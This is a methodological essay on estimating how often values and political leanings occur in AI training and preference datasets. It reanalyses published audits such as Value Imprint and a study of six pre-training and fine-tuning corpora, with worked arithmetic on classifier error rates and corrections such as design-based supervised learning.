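In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the fraction of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. The researchers also simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and sampled 10,000. Sampling by views and score made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made a fifth of the sampled items violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated each estimate.

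The scores do not have to be calibrated. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true share, though the interval widened by up to 63%. But weighting corrects only for the sampling. Pinterest uses a language model to label its sampled items, so the model's false positives remain in the estimate. The company has people check a subsample and suggests correcting the share once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share.

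Weights also matter when measuring a classifier's quality. For one of the prompts that Crayton studied, precision was 0.67 in an audit that deliberately included many difficult responses and 0.96 in one that sampled the models and prompts evenly. An auditor who collects difficult texts to improve a prompt should not report the prompt's error rates from those texts without weighting them.

### Design-based supervised learning

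Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the difference estimator to samples with unequal sampling probabilities and to analyses such as trends and regressions. It replaces the label of every text with an adjusted one:

- for a text without a human label, the prediction
- for a text with a human label, the prediction + (human label − prediction) / sampling probability

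Suppose a group of texts has a predicted probability of 0.14, annotators label a random tenth of them, and only 5% actually have the value. The unlabelled texts keep the prediction of 0.14, while the labelled ones get adjusted labels that average 0.14 + (0.05 − 0.14)/0.1 = −0.76. The average over the whole group is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × (−0.76) = 0.05, which is the true share. The averages are right because the auditor knows the sampling probabilities, although an adjusted label of −0.76 has no meaning for a single text. The predictions come from a model fitted to human labels, usually with cross-validation.

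In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) tested DSL on a task close to a value audit. Annotators had labelled 2,184 passages for solidarity or anti-solidarity towards migrants, including subtypes such as compassion or shared belonging. The researchers kept about 20% of these labels, drawing the same number from each decade, and used them to correct the combined votes of three language models. They repeated this 300 times and compared the resulting shares in each decade with those from all the human labels.

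| Typical error (points) | Four broad labels | Ten detailed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, uncorrected | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Three models' votes, uncorrected | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Three models' votes with DSL | 4.2 | 4.0 |

GPT-5 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, yet its estimated shares were off by seven points or more. The models labelled too many passages as neutral and confused compassion with shared belonging. The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the retained human labels alone, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. The retained labels were also part of the reference, which favours DSL somewhat.

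Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often language-model labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion about whether two groups of texts differ. They used 18 models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from published studies, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

When Baumann and colleagues tested hypotheses using only 100 human labels, they found a difference that did not exist about 10% of the time. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, the rate was 30% to 40%. DSL and a related method reduced false findings to the intended level but missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. These rates do not apply directly to estimating shares. But an auditor comparing chosen and rejected responses is testing this kind of hypothesis, and may have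 too few labels to detect a small difference even after correcting them properly.

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods estimate what the annotators would have said about the whole corpus. If the annotators make mistakes, collecting more of their labels will not correct them. Suppose a careful panel would find a value in 1% of texts, and a single annotator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 compared with the panel. The annotator would find the value in about 2.9% of texts (0.90% correctly and 1.98% wrongly). A majority vote of three such annotators would give 1.1% if their mistakes were independent. If they all misread the definition in the same way, voting would change little. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points higher on F1 than a single reviewer.

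Annotators in many disagreements about values are all making reasonable judgments, so the frequency being estimated is uncertain. Kostikova and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement scores (kappas) of 0.62 and 0.47 for the broad labels in their two batches of passages, and 0.42 and 0.37 for the detailed ones. If 40% of annotators see empathy in each of 100 borderline texts, a majority rule counts none of them and averaging counts 40. In a corpus of 1,000 texts, this changes the estimated frequency of empathy by four percentage points.

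The same person may also answer differently on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, 20% of the pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same annotator received scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings on prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 15 points.

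Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers given without any real opinion, opinions formed on the spot, faults in the task, and settled preferences. Answers of the first kind contain no information about values, so averaging more of them cannot reveal any. The inconsistency in PluriHarms also did not behave like random noise. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. It's not clear that the new verdicts are better, since an annotator could be perfectly consistent by rating every prompt 100.

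An auditor therefore has to decide how many people should label each text. For a fixed number of labels, one annotator per text gives the most precise estimate of the average judgement, because labelling another text adds more information than getting a second opinion on the same one. Estimating the share of texts to which a majority would assign a label requires several people to label every text. In both cases, having several annotators label some of the texts, and having the same annotator label a few twice, shows how much the estimated share depends on who was asked and when.

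## The Value Imprint audit of three alignment datasets

Obi and colleagues labelled several thousand texts from one dataset by hand, then used a classifier to count the values in the whole dataset. Readers can therefore compare each value's share in the hand-labelled texts with its share in the classifier's count. Obi and colleagues also ran the classifier on two other datasets, which had no hand-labelled texts.

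### How the audit worked

Obi and colleagues derived their seven values from 120 articles in journals of philosophy, ethics and technology studies. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. Before that, all five labelled the same 200 texts, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score. Only about six of those texts would have concerned justice, the rarest value, so the score is weak evidence of agreement on that value.

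A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine was labelled Information Seeking because the user wanted to act on the answer immediately, while a question about which branch of the military is largest was labelled Wisdom/Knowledge. The label seems to record which value is at stake, whether or not the reply upholds it. For example, one text labelled Civility/Tolerance asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests describing women as "Wombo".

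The researchers trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on 80% of the labelled texts and tested it on the other 20%. They gave it at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. Because some values were rare, they used class weights and weighted sampling to compensate. They kept the version of the model with the best validation score but don't describe a separate validation set. If they also used the test texts for validation, the published scores are slightly too high.

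| Value | Texts labelled by hand | Share | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 203 | 3.12% | 0.883 |

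The classifier's overall accuracy was 0.80. Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for Empathy and Well-being to a lack of examples, but Justice had the fewest examples and the highest score.

The classifier then labelled 169,352 chosen and 169,352 rejected texts from hh-rlhf. It also labelled 19,578 texts from OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which pairs questions with researched answers, and 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The last row of this table comes from subtraction.

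| Value | hh-rlhf, by hand | hh-rlhf, chosen | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice | 3.12% | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Other four values | 29.16% | 32.69% | 32.71% | 16.12% | 6.82% |

### Two sets of shares for the same corpus

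According to the datasheet published with the audit, the 6,501 texts were a random sample of the larger dataset. If so, the share of texts expressing each value should match the share in hh-rlhf apart from sampling error, which the formula for a random sample gives. The classifier labelled the whole corpus, so its shares have no sampling error.

| Value | By hand | Classifier (chosen) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
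|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 36.96% | 31.71% | −5.25 | 0.60 | 8.8 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 30.75% | 33.84% | +3.09 | 0.57 | 5.4 |
| Justice | 3.12% | 1.76% | −1.36 | 0.22 | 6.3 |

Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. The sample might contain both replies to the same prompt, which would make it less informative than 6,501 independent texts. But even if every text belonged to such a pair and both replies always had the same label, the standard errors would grow only by a factor of 1.4, and the smallest gap would still be 3.8 standard errors.

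A gap between a classifier's count and the true share is normal, and the gaps for Information Seeking and Wisdom are compatible with their F1 scores. The gap for Justice is not. At the published shares, 10,000 texts would include 312 about Justice, and the classifier would flag 176. Even if every flag were right, the classifier would miss 136 Justice texts, and F1 would be:

2 × 176 / (2 × 176 + 0 + 136) = 0.72

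Any false flag would lower it further. To reach the published 0.883, the classifier would have to flag at least 247 of the 10,000 texts. The test texts came from the same 6,501, so the score should also hold for the full corpus, apart from chance variation.

Class weighting makes the low count more surprising, because it usually raises the count of a rare value. Standard balanced weights would give each Justice text about 12 times the weight of an Information Seeking text in training. If the weighted sampling also balanced the classes, each Justice text would have about 140 times the weight.

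### Possible explanations

This arithmetic on published figures suggests that either the classifier or the data differed between the test and the full count, but it can't show which.

Chance may have contributed to the discrepancy, since only about 41 of the test texts were about Justice. Suppose the classifier never flagged a text wrongly and found 56% of Justice texts, as the two shares would then imply. On average it would find 23 of the 41, but an F1 of about 0.88 requires about 32. The probability of finding that many is about 0.3%. If the hand-labelled sample also happened to contain too many Justice texts, and the true share was 2.7%, the probability rises to about 6%. Chance could therefore account for the discrepancy only if the sample overrepresented Justice and the classifier also did unusually well on the test.

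The sample may not have been random in practice. The paper's examples of Justice texts include a request to buy a slave and a defence of hitting a dog. If the researchers sampled too heavily from parts of the dataset with provocative texts like these, the hand-labelled share would be too high. If the classifier's F1 were 0.883 on the full corpus, its count of 1.76% would imply a true share between about 1.4% and 2.2%.

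Overlap between training and test texts could also have inflated the F1 score. The two replies to a prompt share most of their text, and a random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The effect could be large if the researchers labelled pairs together. If they instead drew texts independently from all 338,704, the sample would contain only about 62 complete pairs, too few to matter much.

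The annotators may also have labelled single exchanges while the classifier counted whole conversations, in which case its error rates could differ between the two. The examples printed in the paper contain one request and one reply, but hh-rlhf consists largely of longer conversations. The 128-token limit applied to the test texts as well, so it can't explain the discrepancy by itself, but it would matter if the annotated texts were shorter.

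Finally, the researchers may have retrained the classifier after testing it, so that a different version labelled the corpus.

Obi and colleagues published the hand-labelled texts and the classifier's labels for all the datasets, which might narrow this down. A researcher could look up the classifier's hh-rlhf labels for the 203 Justice texts. If the classifier labelled about 114 or fewer of them as Justice, the version that produced the counts was worse than the tested one. If it labelled 160 or more as Justice, the sample probably differs from the rest of the corpus.

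Obi and colleagues also had people check 500 of the classifier's labels, and 84% were right. That supports the overall accuracy figure, but a random sample of 500 texts from hh-rlhf would include only about nine labelled Justice.

If the sample was random, the hand-labelled shares are the best published estimates for hh-rlhf. They give Justice a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.5%, and they show Information Seeking as more common than Wisdom. The paper's statement that Wisdom was the most common value in all three datasets relies on the classifier's counts, which reverse that order.

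### Chosen and rejected responses

The classifier found almost no difference between chosen and rejected texts. The gaps are 0.13 points for Wisdom, 0.11 for Information Seeking and zero for Justice. Bhatia and colleagues also found only small differences in stance between chosen and rejected responses in other preference datasets.

However, the method would hide many differences. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each example in the dataset as a conversation of several turns that ends in two alternative final replies. Truncation software normally keeps the beginning of a text. If it did so here, the classifier received two identical inputs whenever the shared part of the conversation filled the 128-token limit, and had to give both the same label. Labels that depend mainly on the user's request would also tend to match, even if the replies were very different.

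Other labels do differ within pairs. Arora and colleagues used a language model to label responses in four pooled datasets, including hh-rlhf. In 3,590 pairs, only one of the two responses was labeled as expressing justice. It was the chosen response in 1,859 pairs and the rejected one in 1,731. These differences nearly cancel in the totals, so equal shares among chosen and rejected responses don't show that the paired responses express the same values. For deception the totals differed too, with 685 chosen and 1,095 rejected responses, but deception is not one of the seven values in *Value Imprint*.

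### What a correction would need

For hh-rlhf, an auditor can use the hand-labelled shares directly. WebGPT and Alpaca supplied no labels, so their shares depend entirely on a classifier trained on another dataset. Each correction needs something that the paper does not publish:

| Method | What it needs | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | The confusion matrix, with 42 independent error rates for seven values | Seven F1 scores and the overall accuracy |
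| PCC | Calibrated probabilities for every audited text | The predicted labels |
| EM | The same probabilities, and starting shares that match them | The hand-labelled shares, which do not match scores from a weighted classifier |

The F1 scores can't replace the confusion matrix. If 3.12% of the test texts were about Justice, an F1 of 0.883 could mean either a sensitivity of 0.79 with no false positives or a sensitivity of 1 with a false-positive rate of 0.85%. That rate is five times the share of Alpaca texts labelled Justice and more than 20 times the share in WebGPT, so the score is compatible with every Justice label in both datasets being wrong.

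Using EM would also require correcting for the double weighting. If the class weights and the sampling were each enough to balance the classes, together they would make the classifier's probabilities suit a corpus with 34% Justice and 3% Information Seeking, almost the reverse of the real proportions.

A researcher could use the released annotations to recover much of the missing information. Comparing the hand labels with the released predictions would give a confusion matrix, but the classifier was trained on about 80% of the hand-labeled texts, so the error rates would look too low. Retraining the classifier with cross-validation would be better, and would yield both a confusion matrix and probabilities to calibrate.

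Even then, ACC and EM would work on WebGPT and Alpaca only if the texts within each value resembled those in hh-rlhf, which is doubtful. A classifier that learned Justice from about 160 texts, some about slavery or beating dogs, might not recognise it in a factual answer about voting rights. PCC would need reliable probabilities for such answers, but the classifier had seen hardly any of them. The 128 tokens would also cover a different part of a long conversation than of a question with its answer.

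Obi and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not work for specialised data such as code and mathematics. The classifier must still assign one of the seven values to any such text. Labels from the two datasets would address these problems, and a few hundred for each would be enough to check the common values.

### Which conclusions survive

The error rates in this part are invented, because the real ones are not published. They show how far the conclusions depend on them. Take this confusion matrix, with the other five values combined:

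| True value | Labelled Wisdom | Labelled Information Seeking | Labelled as another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Information Seeking | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Another value | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Applied to the hand-labelled shares, it reproduces the classifier's counts for hh-rlhf to within about 0.1 points, and the F1 scores for Wisdom and Information Seeking to within 0.01. Many other matrices would fit about as well. Correcting the published counts with this one gives:

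| Dataset | Wisdom | Information Seeking | Other five values |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, chosen | 33.8% → 30.7% | 31.7% → 37.1% | 34.5% → 32.2% |
| WebGPT | 78.2% → 91.3% | 5.7% → −2.2% | 16.2% → 10.9% |
| Alpaca | 66.6% → 74.0% | 26.5% → 26.3% | 7.0% → −0.3% |

Wisdom's share rises by 13 points in WebGPT and 7 points in Alpaca, and it remains by far the most common value in both. The negative shares show that this matrix can't be exactly right for either dataset. In WebGPT, for example, mislabelled Wisdom texts alone would account for more Information Seeking labels than the classifier assigned. In Alpaca, errors on the two common values could account for all the texts labelled with the other five.

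The ranking can also be checked without assuming any error rates. Another value would overtake Wisdom in WebGPT only if the classifier had wrongly labelled at least 31% of all texts as Wisdom. In Alpaca, the figure is 20%, and nearly all of those texts would have to be Information Seeking. The classifier's total error rate on its own test set was about 20%, and its mistakes were spread across many values, so Wisdom's lead looks safe in WebGPT and fairly safe in Alpaca. In hh-rlhf, mislabelling 1.1% of texts would be enough to reverse the top two values, and the hand labels suggest that this happened.

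Together, the two values account for 68% of the hand-labelled texts in hh-rlhf. A separate analysis gives modest further evidence that informational content predominates. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) selected 18,064 hh-rlhf examples in which users made claims, and most concerned facts or knowledge, though selecting for claims may have favoured such examples.

The shares of Justice are much less certain. One set of test results that gives an F1 of 0.883 is 36 flagged texts, 34 of them correct, out of 41 about Justice. That would mean a sensitivity of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.16%. The table applies these rates and three other invented combinations:

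| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Justice in Alpaca (0.17% reported) | Justice in WebGPT (0.04% reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.16% | 0.01% | −0.14% |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.85% | 0.20% |

The negative result is weak evidence that the classifier behaves differently on WebGPT, because the assumed false-positive rate is based on just two misclassified texts. The 95% interval for that rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.6%.

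Justice is almost certainly rare in both datasets. For its true share to reach 1%, the classifier would have to miss at least 83% of Justice texts in Alpaca and 96% in WebGPT. But the reported shares correspond to about 88 texts in Alpaca and 8 in WebGPT, and the true numbers could be several times higher or close to zero. The reported share is also four times as high in Alpaca as in WebGPT, but this ratio holds only if the classifier makes no false positives and is equally sensitive on both.

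### The authors' warning and later use of the labels

Obi and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as ["absolutes instead of pointers to guide better RLHF dataset curation"]. That warning is compatible with concluding that these datasets contain much more about information than about justice. They also propose that language models for some uses, such as medicine or products for children, should meet "value thresholds" before release. If regulators or developers based such thresholds on each value's share of the training data, they would need more accurate estimates than these counts provide.

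In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) used the individual labels to train a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer. They divided about 169,000 pairs from hh-rlhf into seven groups by *Value Imprint* category and gave each group its own parameters. The model predicted 64% of preferences correctly, compared with 61% for a baseline that ignored the groups. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely within each group.

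Annotators had labelled only 6,501 texts, so the classifier's labels must have determined the grouping of at least 96% of the pairs. Each wrong label puts a pair in the wrong group and blurs the differences between groups. Judging by the classifier's test accuracy, about one pair in five would be in the wrong group. The problem is probably worst for Empathy, which had an F1 of 0.629. If precision equals sensitivity, 37% of the pairs in that group would belong elsewhere.

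## Audits that use language models as labellers

Obi and colleagues trained their own classifier. Several newer audits instead prompt a large language model with definitions of the labels. The same formula relates the share of texts the model flags to the true share, but the auditor may know even less about the model's errors, because prompting doesn't require the annotated texts needed to measure them.

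### Political content in six training datasets

In the 2026 version of their audit, Ceron and colleagues measured how much left- and right-leaning text went into three open language models: OLMo 3, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B. They drew uniform random samples from the larger datasets and processed the smallest, OLMo 3's preference data, in full. They excluded code and mathematics subsets and any texts not in English. Each remaining text was labelled left, right or neutral. Neutral covers both non-political texts and political texts with no evident leaning.

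| Dataset | Used for | Texts | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
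| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

By these counts, left-leaning texts outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The fine-tuning and preference data contain less political text than the pre-training data, but the imbalance in them is greater.

Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B each labelled the texts as left, right or neutral. A text counted as neutral only if both models labelled it neutral. If only one did, the other model's label counted. If one model labelled the text left and the other right, Gemma's label counted.

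Ceron and colleagues tested this rule on 2,923 news articles that human annotators had labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and it wrongly gave a political label to 14% of the neutral ones. Qwen alone would have mislabelled about 10% of the neutral articles, and Gemma alone 9%. The published scores imply that both models flagged only about 5% of them. Requiring both to flag a text would therefore have cut the false-positive rate by nearly two thirds, but it would also have reduced the share of political articles flagged from 70% to about 52%. That would probably be a good trade for a rare label. Ceron and colleagues preferred to miss fewer political articles because a later stage of their analysis could filter out false positives, but the percentages in the table are from before that stage.

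### Why the news error rates do not fit web text

With these error rates an auditor could try to correct the count. The labeller gave a political label to 6.0% of Dolma3. Using a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.14, the corrected share of political text is:

(0.060 − 0.14) / (0.70 − 0.14) = −14%

The 14% false-positive rate comes from 1,148 neutral news articles and has a standard error of only about one point, so chance can't explain a result this far below zero. The false-positive rate must be lower on Dolma3 than on news. Even if every flag were wrong, it could not be much above 6% in Dolma3 or 2.6% in the fine-tuning data.

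This is probably because neutral news articles often report on politics, whereas most neutral web pages don't mention it. Ceron and colleagues ran a topic model on 30,000 texts that the labeller had called neutral, 5,000 from each dataset. The largest groups included casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic. A group about government and elections held only 658 texts, or 2.2%. If the labeller made mistakes only on texts of that kind, at the rate seen in news, it would wrongly flag about 0.4% of all neutral texts. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the true rate is a fraction of a percent.

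A second test used documents from Dolma3 itself. Two annotators read 200 documents and recorded each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. Ceron and colleagues converted the stances into leanings and kept 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents. The labeller correctly identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. They left out the neutral documents because a text with no stance on these eight issues may still express some other political view. The test therefore does not measure the false-positive rate for neutral web text, which makes up well over 90% of every dataset.

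### How much a small false-positive rate matters

This gap could affect the right-leaning share of the fine-tuning data most, because that share is based on only 523 flagged texts out of 144,927. The table shows what would be left if the labeller had wrongly called a small fraction of neutral texts right-leaning and the same fraction left-leaning, and had made no other errors.

| Neutral texts wrongly called right-leaning | False flags among the 523 | Right-leaning share | Left-to-right ratio |
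|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | about 141 | 0.26% | 8.2 |
| 0.3% | about 426 | 0.07% | about 30 |

Even with a specificity of 99.7%, which would be excellent on almost any benchmark, four in five of the right-leaning flags would be wrong. The audit's appendix also covers the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, an older model, and reports a right-leaning share of 0.12%. A false-positive rate of about 0.13% would account for that entire share.

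If these errors fell equally on both sides, the real imbalance would be larger than the reported one. If the labeller mislabelled more neutral texts as left-leaning than as right-leaning, the real imbalance could be smaller. Some flagged texts are also hard to classify. One of the most common topics in both left- and right-leaning fine-tuning texts has the keywords "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", and seems to consist of replies in which an assistant declines to write something offensive. The codebook determines whether annotators would label such a reply left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

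Still, even if every right-leaning flag were correct, at least 44% of the left-leaning flags in Dolma3 and 84% of those in the fine-tuning data would have to be false to remove the left's lead. The direction of the imbalance therefore looks fairly reliable, but its estimated size does not. An auditor could have people read 200 of the 523 texts flagged as right-leaning to estimate the fraction flagged correctly to within about seven percentage points.

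### Unequal recall and the Dolma3 ratio

The labeller also misses a larger proportion of left-leaning texts than of right-leaning ones, which on its own makes the raw ratio too low. Multiplying the ratio by the right-leaning recall and dividing by the left-leaning recall corrects for only this error. With the rates from the Dolma3 documents, 1.77 becomes 1.77 × 0.89/0.81, or about 1.9. With the rates from news articles, it becomes 1.77 × 0.75/0.59, or about 2.3.

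The labeller also confuses left- and right-leaning documents. Only 85% of the Dolma3 test documents it labelled right-leaning were right-leaning. The test set contained no neutral documents, so the rest must have been left-leaning, and the scores imply there were ten. It labelled only two right-leaning documents as left-leaning. Solving for the left- and right-leaning shares with these error rates gives a ratio of 2.6.

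The published 95% interval for Dolma3 is 1.73 to 1.82. All three corrected ratios lie outside it because Ceron and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the labelled texts, which leaves the labeller's errors unchanged. None of the three is strictly a better estimate than 1.77, since they all assume that the labeller never flags a neutral text. They show how much the ratio changes under error rates that the audit reports.

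Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their models often mislabel left-leaning texts as neutral, and that the audit may therefore underestimate the left-leaning share. They are right about the effect of missed texts, but this doesn't establish how many of the flags are false.

The paper also includes a check that it describes as classifier-free. This check used the human labels on the news articles to class 74 outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, then counted how many texts in the pre-training data came from each. In Dolma3, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of texts and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. RefinedWeb and Dolmino3 showed a similar imbalance.

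This is useful evidence that the lead is real, but it is weaker than it first appears. Ceron and colleagues counted only texts that the labeller had already called left or right, so the check still depends on the labeller. Left-leaning outlets supply 80% to 86% of the matched texts, but they also make up 79% of the list, so they would supply 79% if every outlet contributed equally. In Dolma3, only about a fifth of the flagged texts were matched, and most political text on the web comes from sources not on the list. The fine-tuning and preference data have no web addresses, so the check can't be run on the two datasets with the highest ratios.

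### From political shares to model behaviour

For its other main result, the audit used GPT-5.4 mini to label whether texts supported or opposed each of the eight policies, then compared the balance in each dataset with the answers of the model trained on it. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset. For Pythia it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, and Ceron and colleagues stress that it doesn't show causation.

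Labelling errors that make an estimated share badly wrong can have little effect on a correlation. If mislabelling shrank every policy's balance by the same factor, the correlation would not change. Errors that differ between policies are more of a problem. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and also in the models, which Ceron and colleagues count as support for a link between the two. But GPT-5.4 mini also had its lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order, so mislabelling could explain part of the weak stance in the data.

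### Extracting values from preference data

Most researchers who use language models to find values in preference data do so to build training sets. Arora and colleagues had a small model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, list the values for each response, and they built 15 training subsets from these lists. For each value, they kept the pairs in which the model had listed it for exactly one response. If that was the rejected response, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels so that training would always reward the value.

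Empathy is counted in 31,157 chosen and 35,352 rejected responses, but these figures omit every pair in which both responses were empathetic. Because empathy is a default trait of chatbots, there could be many such pairs, so the counts don't show what share of responses are empathetic. Each omitted pair would add one to both counts, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The counts can therefore still show whether a value is more common in chosen or rejected responses, as long as the labels are right.

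Choosing pairs this way also concentrates the labeller's mistakes. Suppose that both responses in each of 100 pairs express empathy, and that the model detects it 80% of the time, independently for each response. It will label exactly one response as empathetic in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the pairs. Those 32 pairs go into the empathy training set even though both responses express empathy. A precision check would not catch this, because the response labelled as empathetic is empathetic. To find the error, the annotators would have to read the other response too.

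Arora and colleagues checked the marked responses with human annotators and two larger models. Llama-3.3-70B identified the intended value in 81% of them and Mistral-Small-24B in 72%, close to the human average of 77%. But the larger models listed about five of the 16 possible values per response, and picking the same number at random would include the intended value 29% of the time. These results support using the subsets for training, but like the annotators' checks, they measure only precision.

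*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* used Qwen-3.6-27B to judge pairs of responses on 66 values. For each value, the model returned three probabilities: one for the first response, one for the second and one for neither. The researchers called a pair relevant to a value when the first two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. By this rule, 275,377 of 334,610 pairs (82%) were relevant to at least one value. The researchers then assigned 4,000 pairs to each of 49 values and dropped the other 17 for lack of data.

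The 82% is a poor measure of how value-laden the data are, because the judge had 66 chances per pair to find a value relevant by mistake. If it made this mistake 2.6% of the time for each value, and the errors were independent, it would call 82% of pairs relevant to at least one value even if none were. Errors on the same pair are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller.

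The probabilities themselves would suit an audit better than the cut-off. A pair with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 falls short of the cut-off and counts as zero, although these probabilities imply an 80% chance that the value distinguishes the two responses. PCC would add 0.8 for this pair. An auditor would first have to calibrate the probabilities on hand-labelled pairs. The result would be the share of pairs in which a value distinguishes the responses, not the share of responses that express it.

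*From Preference Data to Personalization* comes closer to an audit. It used a language model to score how far each response agrees with the user, from 0 to 6. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the Community Alignment dataset. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, and two other grading models gave gaps in the same direction.

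An 8% disagreement rate leaves the larger gaps plausible, but it is several times the smallest gap, which is 1.5 points. Grader error could explain that gap if the grader makes different mistakes on preferred and rejected responses. Agreement between three graders helps rule this out only if they don't share a bias.

### Open-ended lists of values

Arora and colleagues took both their prompt and the idea of letting a model name the values from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). That study examined conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models in February 2025, not training data. From a random sample of 700,000 conversations, the researchers kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant had shown in each conversation, naming each value in one to four words. The lists contained 3,307 distinct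 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04%.

An open list can turn up values that no taxonomy would have included, and Huang and colleagues used rare entries such as "dominance" to find conversations in which users may have got round Claude's safeguards. But it has a basic weakness for measuring the share of conversations that show a value, because a value can be present without being listed. The model wrote down about four values per conversation and was never asked whether a given conversation showed honesty, so a reply could be honest, clear and thorough but have only "clarity" on its list.

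Similar names can also split the count for a single value. Among the values users expressed, "clarity" appeared in 2.2% of conversations and "clear communication" in 1.4%. If the two mean the same thing, their combined share is between 2.2% and 3.6%, depending on how often they appear in the same conversation. Huang and colleagues grouped the names for the assistant's values into 266 clusters and then into five broad categories, which reduces the problem. But their figures for the broad categories, such as 31.4% for practical values, are fractions of all the values listed, not of conversations.

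The measured share also depends on which conversations are counted. A rate of 23.4% for helpfulness among the subjective conversations equals about 72,000 conversations, or 10.3% of the original 700,000. The share among all conversations could be far higher, because answering a factual question is also helpful.

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations and judged the assistant's values to be right in 98.8% of cases. They saw the model's list before deciding whether it covered the values they would have named, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The sample was also too small to measure accuracy on a value that occurs in 0.04% of conversations. The researchers point out that Claude was labelling Claude's replies and might be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasised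 it, though they think it might also recognise the principles behind a reply more accurately.

An auditor of training data could use an open list to decide which values to look for and then switch to closed questions. The language model would answer a question such as "does this text express honesty?" for every text, and annotators would answer it for a random sample. The auditor could then compare the answers on that sample to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity, which can't be estimated from an open list.

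### When correcting for error rates makes things worse

*Value Imprint*, the political audit and these studies of preference data all report counts without correcting for the labeller's error rates. A correction would not always have helped, because a language model's errors can depend on features of the text that vary within a corpus.

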